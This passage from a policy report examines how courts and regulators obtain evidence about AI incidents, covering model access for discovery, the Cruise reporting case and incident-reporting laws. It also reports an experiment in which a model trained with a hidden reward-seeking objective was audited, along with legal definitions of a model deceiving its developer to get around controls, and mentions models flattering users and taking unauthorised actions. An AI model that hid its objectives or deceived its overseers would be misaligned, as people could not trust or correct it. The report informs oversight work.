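Access to the models is a more urgent problem. Several of the early suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Experts could repeat the original conversations only if OpenAI has kept the model and a court lets them use it.

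### Four levels of access

A request for "access to the model" can mean several things.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What they can investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The answers an ordinary customer would get | How the current model behaves |
| Queries with reasoning traces and settings | The original version and inputs, with the system prompt, sampling settings and reasoning | Whether a failure recurs, and which changes to the input prevent it |
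| Weights | The model itself, to run and examine | Its internal activity, and its behaviour after further training |
| Training data and internal documents | Training records, test results, staff messages | Where a behaviour may have come from, and what the company knew |

These levels of access don't have to be granted in order. A court could require a company to hand over its test results but not its weights. For a claim of carelessness, this may be better, because a message warning that a model encourages delusions is easier for a jury to understand than a measurement of the model's internal activity.

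For the invoice agent, the second level would probably be enough to test whether a missing warning caused the payment. If investigators suspected that someone had trained the model to favour certain payees, they would need the weights to test this and the training records to find out who did it.

Querying a model costs little and needs no court order, but lawyers can choose which results to present. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. A jury that never heard about the other attempts would take that answer for normal behaviour. Law360's *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal judge in a copyright case let lawyers keep their ChatGPT prompts and tests confidential, even though they had put some of the results in their complaint. An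 expert who presents such tests to a jury should disclose the number of attempts and how each was chosen.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment on how much access matters. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to give answers it predicted reward models would score highly, even when users would not want those answers. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. One preference the researchers invented for them was for chocolate in recipes, even where it did not belong.

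Four teams had three days to identify a model's objective without being told what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, examining the model's internal activity and trying to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send queries to the model and did not find the objective.

This result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team limited to queries would still have been one in four. All three successful teams had both weights and data, so their success does not show which was more useful. The training data also contained documents describing the reward models' invented preferences, and a developer's real records might contain nothing so explicit.

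Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents with investigative tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These rates are high enough to make the agents useful for generating leads, but too low for an expert to present an agent's conclusion in court without checking it.

A larger test in 2026, called AuditBench, planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour across 56 models. The investigating agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts, while tools for reading internal activity sometimes helped, but less. So outsiders limited to queries can sometimes find hidden behaviour, particularly if they can send many of them. But the researchers knew what they had planted and could check the agent's answers, whereas investigators of a real incident can't be sure there is anything to find.

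### Protecting weights and users

AI companies have a stronger reason than Cybergenetics to fear a leak. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Experts can examine a model's weights without taking a copy. Barr's team read Toyota's code in a secure room, and a court could order something similar for a model, with enough computing power to run it. The room's network could limit how much data leaves. At 100 megabytes a day, an expert could export notes and test results, but copying a terabyte would take 27 years. It would be better for an independent party to host the room, because the developer might learn the other side's strategy by watching the experts work.

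Supervised remote queries are a cheaper option. The expert writes the tests, the developer runs them on the preserved model, and an independent supervisor watches and keeps the results. This would suit counterfactual tests, which need the original model but don't require the expert to have a copy of its weights. The supervisor would have to confirm that the developer used the right version.

Protecting users' privacy requires different measures. A family needs one person's conversations, which a court can order without exposing anyone else's. Showing how often ChatGPT encourages delusions requires many users' chats, and removing names may not protect those users, since people often describe their own lives in detail. The court could let experts search the chats in a secure room and leave with only counts and redacted examples. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation*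 (2025) describes a debate over whether Wang's earlier preservation order went too far, and a narrower search would address part of that criticism.

### Who can afford to look

All of this costs money, and the defendants in *Chun* had to pay for their own code review. A single defendant with a public defender has nobody to share the cost with, but parties in coordinated cases can split it. If a review costs $1 million, 33 plaintiffs who share it pay about $30,000 each.

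A court could appoint a neutral expert and divide the fee according to what each side can afford. This would also help a judge decide between two well-paid experts who disagree. But in *Chun*, two independent reviewers missed the fuel-cell correction, so the parties' own experts should still be able to question the neutral expert's work and repeat the important tests.

Protective orders can make the inequality worse. Pickett's lawyers proposed to use the code only for his defence. This helped protect Cybergenetics, but the next defendant would have had to start again, while the company learns from every case. A judge could let lawyers in related cases share findings under the same restrictions, and could publish any fault that affects other people, as the New Jersey court did with the breathalyser.

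Discovery may also change what companies write down. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that AI companies' warnings about their own products give plaintiffs evidence that harm was foreseeable, and expect company lawyers to push for less candour. Ganesh predicts instead that companies with thorough records of safety testing will fare better in court. These predictions are compatible because good records help a company that fixed the problems it found but hurt one that found a serious problem and released the model anyway. A company that avoids testing will have fewer embarrassing documents, but plaintiffs can use the lack of tests as evidence of carelessness, much as Barr used Toyota's lack of a bug-tracking system.

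## Who investigates AI incidents and with what powers

Discovery starts only when someone sues, and by then the logs may be gone. A public investigator can start the day after an incident, without waiting for a lawsuit. The United States has no federal body dedicated to investigating AI incidents, so the work falls to transport investigators, regulators and the companies themselves. These investigators differ greatly in their powers to obtain evidence, and also in how courts can use what they find.

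| | No-blame investigator | Regulator | The company itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the evidence | The investigator's staff, helped by experts from the companies involved | Often the company, which reports to the regulator | Its own staff, or consultants it hires |
| Who can compel it | The investigator, by subpoena | The regulator, by formal demands and fines | No outsider |
| What the public sees | A full report and much of the evidence | Penalties and orders, with less of the evidence | Whatever the company chooses |
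| Use in a damages suit | For the NTSB, the facts but not the conclusions | Possible under the ordinary rules of evidence | Possible, unless legal privilege protects it |

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or order a recall.

The board can't employ a specialist in every aircraft, train and car, so it uses a party system. It invites companies and agencies whose staff or products were involved to supply technical experts, who work under the board's lead investigator. An air crash investigation might include the airline, the aircraft's maker and the pilots' union. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming compensation can't take part. The parties see evidence early and can propose conclusions, but the board decides what goes in its report.

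This gives companies special access to evidence about their own mistakes. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned in 2000 that the parties are often defendants in the lawsuits that follow, and recommended that the board use more outside experts. The parties keep some check on each other when their interests conflict. If the NTSB investigated the invoice agent's payment, the model's developer would have a strong reason to point out a bug in the customer's scaffolding, and the customer would have a strong reason to point out a flaw in the model. This check is weaker when one company holds most of the evidence, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

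Companies cooperate partly because the NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. In 2018 Tesla publicly blamed the driver for a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, while the NTSB was still investigating. The board removed Tesla as a party to the investigation, although Tesla said it had withdrawn. The board could still have subpoenaed Tesla's data.

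Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this bar only to the report containing the board's conclusions, so the investigators' factual reports remain admissible. In the lawsuit over the Tesla crash in Katy, for example, the parties can probably use the pedal data the NTSB gathered, but they may not show the jury the board's finding of probable cause.

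### Britain's inspectors for automated vehicles

Britain has adapted this model to self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving those that the government has authorised. They investigate to understand and reduce the risks, and the Act states that their purpose is not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, demand information and take away evidence, and anyone who obstructs them commits an offence.

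The Act leaves enforcement to others, so the inspectors can concentrate on causes. A separate part makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information about its vehicles or to withhold safety information, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. This gives companies a strong reason to tell the regulator the truth.

The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no track record. Their remit is also narrow. They could investigate a car whose model failed to recognise a pedestrian, but not an AI agent that paid a fraudster.

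### What Cruise told officials

Regulators often learn about a failure from the company responsible, and that company may leave out the most important part. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

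Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. They tried to play a video of the whole event, but in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they did not say aloud that the car had dragged her. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop and had learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this, but the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

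Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders had not meant to deceive regulators with the video. It blamed poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Staff had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision.

Cruise also commissioned a technical review from Exponent, the firm that had earlier worked for Toyota's defence. Exponent found that the car's software got the woman's position wrong and classified the collision as a side impact. The software then followed a rule that is sensible after a minor side impact and moved the car out of traffic. One camera had her legs in view, but the system did not keep track of them. This explanation is much more precise than any that anyone could give for Bookout's crash, because Cruise had detailed logs. But Cruise chose and paid the reviewers, and the public could read their findings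 only because Cruise released them.

Cruise's fines were small for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, it also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million and were for what Cruise told officials or left out, not for the crash itself. Losing its permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

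### Duties to report AI incidents

NHTSA could punish Cruise for an incomplete report because the agency already required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Similar reporting duties now cover some other AI systems.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The national authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the rules |
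| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

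Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It applies only to high-risk systems. The EU has postponed its rules for those systems, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

The two states define frontier models, the most advanced kind, by the computing used to train them: more than 10²⁶ operations. California requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

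- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, leads to actual harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

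These thresholds are high. The four Claude models that entered real systems injured nobody, so Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026. The draft did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers. A low threshold would give investigators more near misses to learn from, but also more reports of events that turn out to be trivial.

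Reporting deadlines matter because evidence can be deleted. Suppose an agent causes harm, its developer discovers this 20 days later, and the provider deletes customers' records after 30 days. With a 15-day deadline, the report could arrive on day 35, five days after the records were deleted. With a 72-hour deadline, it would arrive by day 23, leaving the authority a week to ask the provider to keep the records. But neither deadline helps if the developer takes months to notice the harm, as Anthropic did with one of its four incidents.

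Article 73 protects the evidence more directly. Before telling the authorities, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wanted to correct an agent's memory would first have to report the incident or preserve a copy. The state laws have no comparable rule.

### What regulators can demand after a report

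A report gives a regulator only the company's first account. To check it, the regulator needs the records or the model itself.

The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these don't show whether the provider has complied, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the provider's ordinary interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Ordinary queries might not expose a hidden objective like the one Anthropic's researchers planted, so finding it could depend on the power to require deeper access.

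A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times what Cruise paid in fines. The office must protect trade secrets, so an injured person may never see what it finds.

California relies much more on disclosure. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives the emergency services office no explicit power to examine a model. Incident reports sent to the office are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary, which could show how common incidents are but would be little help in explaining any one of them.

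### Self-investigation and outside testers

A company can investigate its own model faster than anyone else because it has the weights, the training records and the people who built the system, and needs nobody's permission to use them. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts within weeks, which an outside body would have struggled to do. It also published conclusions that embarrassed it, and revised its first, more favourable account. But it did so by choice, and a company can also choose to withhold what it learns, as Toyota did when it kept its 2007 findings on trapped pedals from NHTSA.

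Outside investigators can get a company to correct its account of an incident even without legal powers. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' emails. That September, Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in data saved after a system crash. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, repeatedly questioned Microsoft about this explanation. Microsoft eventually admitted that it had no evidence for the leak, and it corrected its public account in March 2024. The board had no subpoena power and depended on Microsoft's cooperation. It also depended on the government's support, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

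Outsiders who rely on a company's answers can repeat its mistakes, as NASA may have done with what Toyota told it about the Camry's memory. An outside tester can avoid some of these mistakes by running its own experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models by agreement with their developers. In 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT and its agent product. The institute's test of Mythos 5 was also useful because it produced unauthorised actions without the misconfiguration in Anthropic's exercises.

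The institute's tests can show that a model is prone to a kind of failure. To establish what happened in a particular customer's system, the institute would need that customer's logs, which it has no legal power to demand.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who already knows the company's systems could start investigating an incident quickly, but one who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

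### The bills before Congress

Three bills pending in Congress in December 2026 would give the federal government much more power over frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Its sponsors also want mandatory incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses an immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

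The other two rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and its sponsor has revised it since July. Under the July version, the largest developers would have had to hire a verifier and give it unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). That version also covered loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident required no harm, and that developers would have had 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in the Great American AI Act.

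These evaluators would already know the model, which would give them an advantage over an investigator who arrived after an incident. But they might also have approved it. If the model caused harm after passing their tests, someone would probably need to judge whether the tests were good enough, and the evaluators would be poorly placed to do so. Congress faced the same problem in transport, and in the 1970s it made the NTSB independent of the Department of Transportation so that the board could freely criticise the department's regulators.

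Other bills come closer to creating a dedicated investigator. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A similar plan has support from both parties (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board limited to cyberattacks could have examined the Claude incidents but not the suicides at issue in the ChatGPT lawsuits.

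Two other bills would collect information but not necessarily find causes. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Senator Mark Warner's bill would set up incident databases and a risk board at NIST, the federal standards agency. It would also require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The agency's copy could later be valuable evidence for investigators because the developer could not have changed it.

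In the meantime, Congress can investigate incidents. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about its role in a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that a Senate subcommittee planned an investigation. A committee can attract attention and issue subpoenas, but it rarely has the technical staff to replay an agent or test a model's weights.

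### The case against a dedicated investigator

Investigating one AI incident can be useful to many people, because thousands of companies may use the same model. One objection is that AI incidents have too little in common, since two failures may involve different models, tools and customers, while air accident investigators have decades of records on similar aircraft. But investigators of Qantas Flight 72 studied a fault that had occurred only three times, and Airbus used what they learned to protect the rest of its fleet.

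AI systems also change quickly. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than ten months after the update that made it flatter users, so a 20-month investigation would have ended long after most users had moved to other models. An AI investigator would need to issue early findings within weeks, as the NTSB sometimes does with urgent recommendations. It would also need the power to order companies, on the first day, to preserve models and logs, even if examining them took months.

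An AI board would struggle to hire experts, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, often for far more than a government would pay. A party system would let the board borrow them, but because there are only a few leading developers, most of the available experts would come from the company under investigation or its direct rivals. The board would therefore need enough staff of its own to repeat the most important tests, which is a reason to start with a handful of serious incidents a year.

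The hardest objection is that companies may disclose less if the findings help people sue them. The SAFE AI Act would worsen this conflict, because it would both require incident reports and make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to third parties. FAS, a science policy group, has proposed a voluntary national hub for incident reports. Aviation offers some encouragement. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. But an AI company has more to lose than a pilot by volunteering information, and it could report harmless near misses but not the incidents most likely to end in court.

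Congress could instead require reports of serious incidents and adopt the NTSB's rule, which keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits but leaves the facts available. The rule would disadvantage injured people more in AI cases than in transport cases. A jury can understand a pedal reading without much help, but it may learn little from a model's logs until someone has paid for thousands of replays. An AI board could reduce this disadvantage by treating its test results as facts, so that both sides could use the replay rates in court and make their own arguments about what caused the harm.
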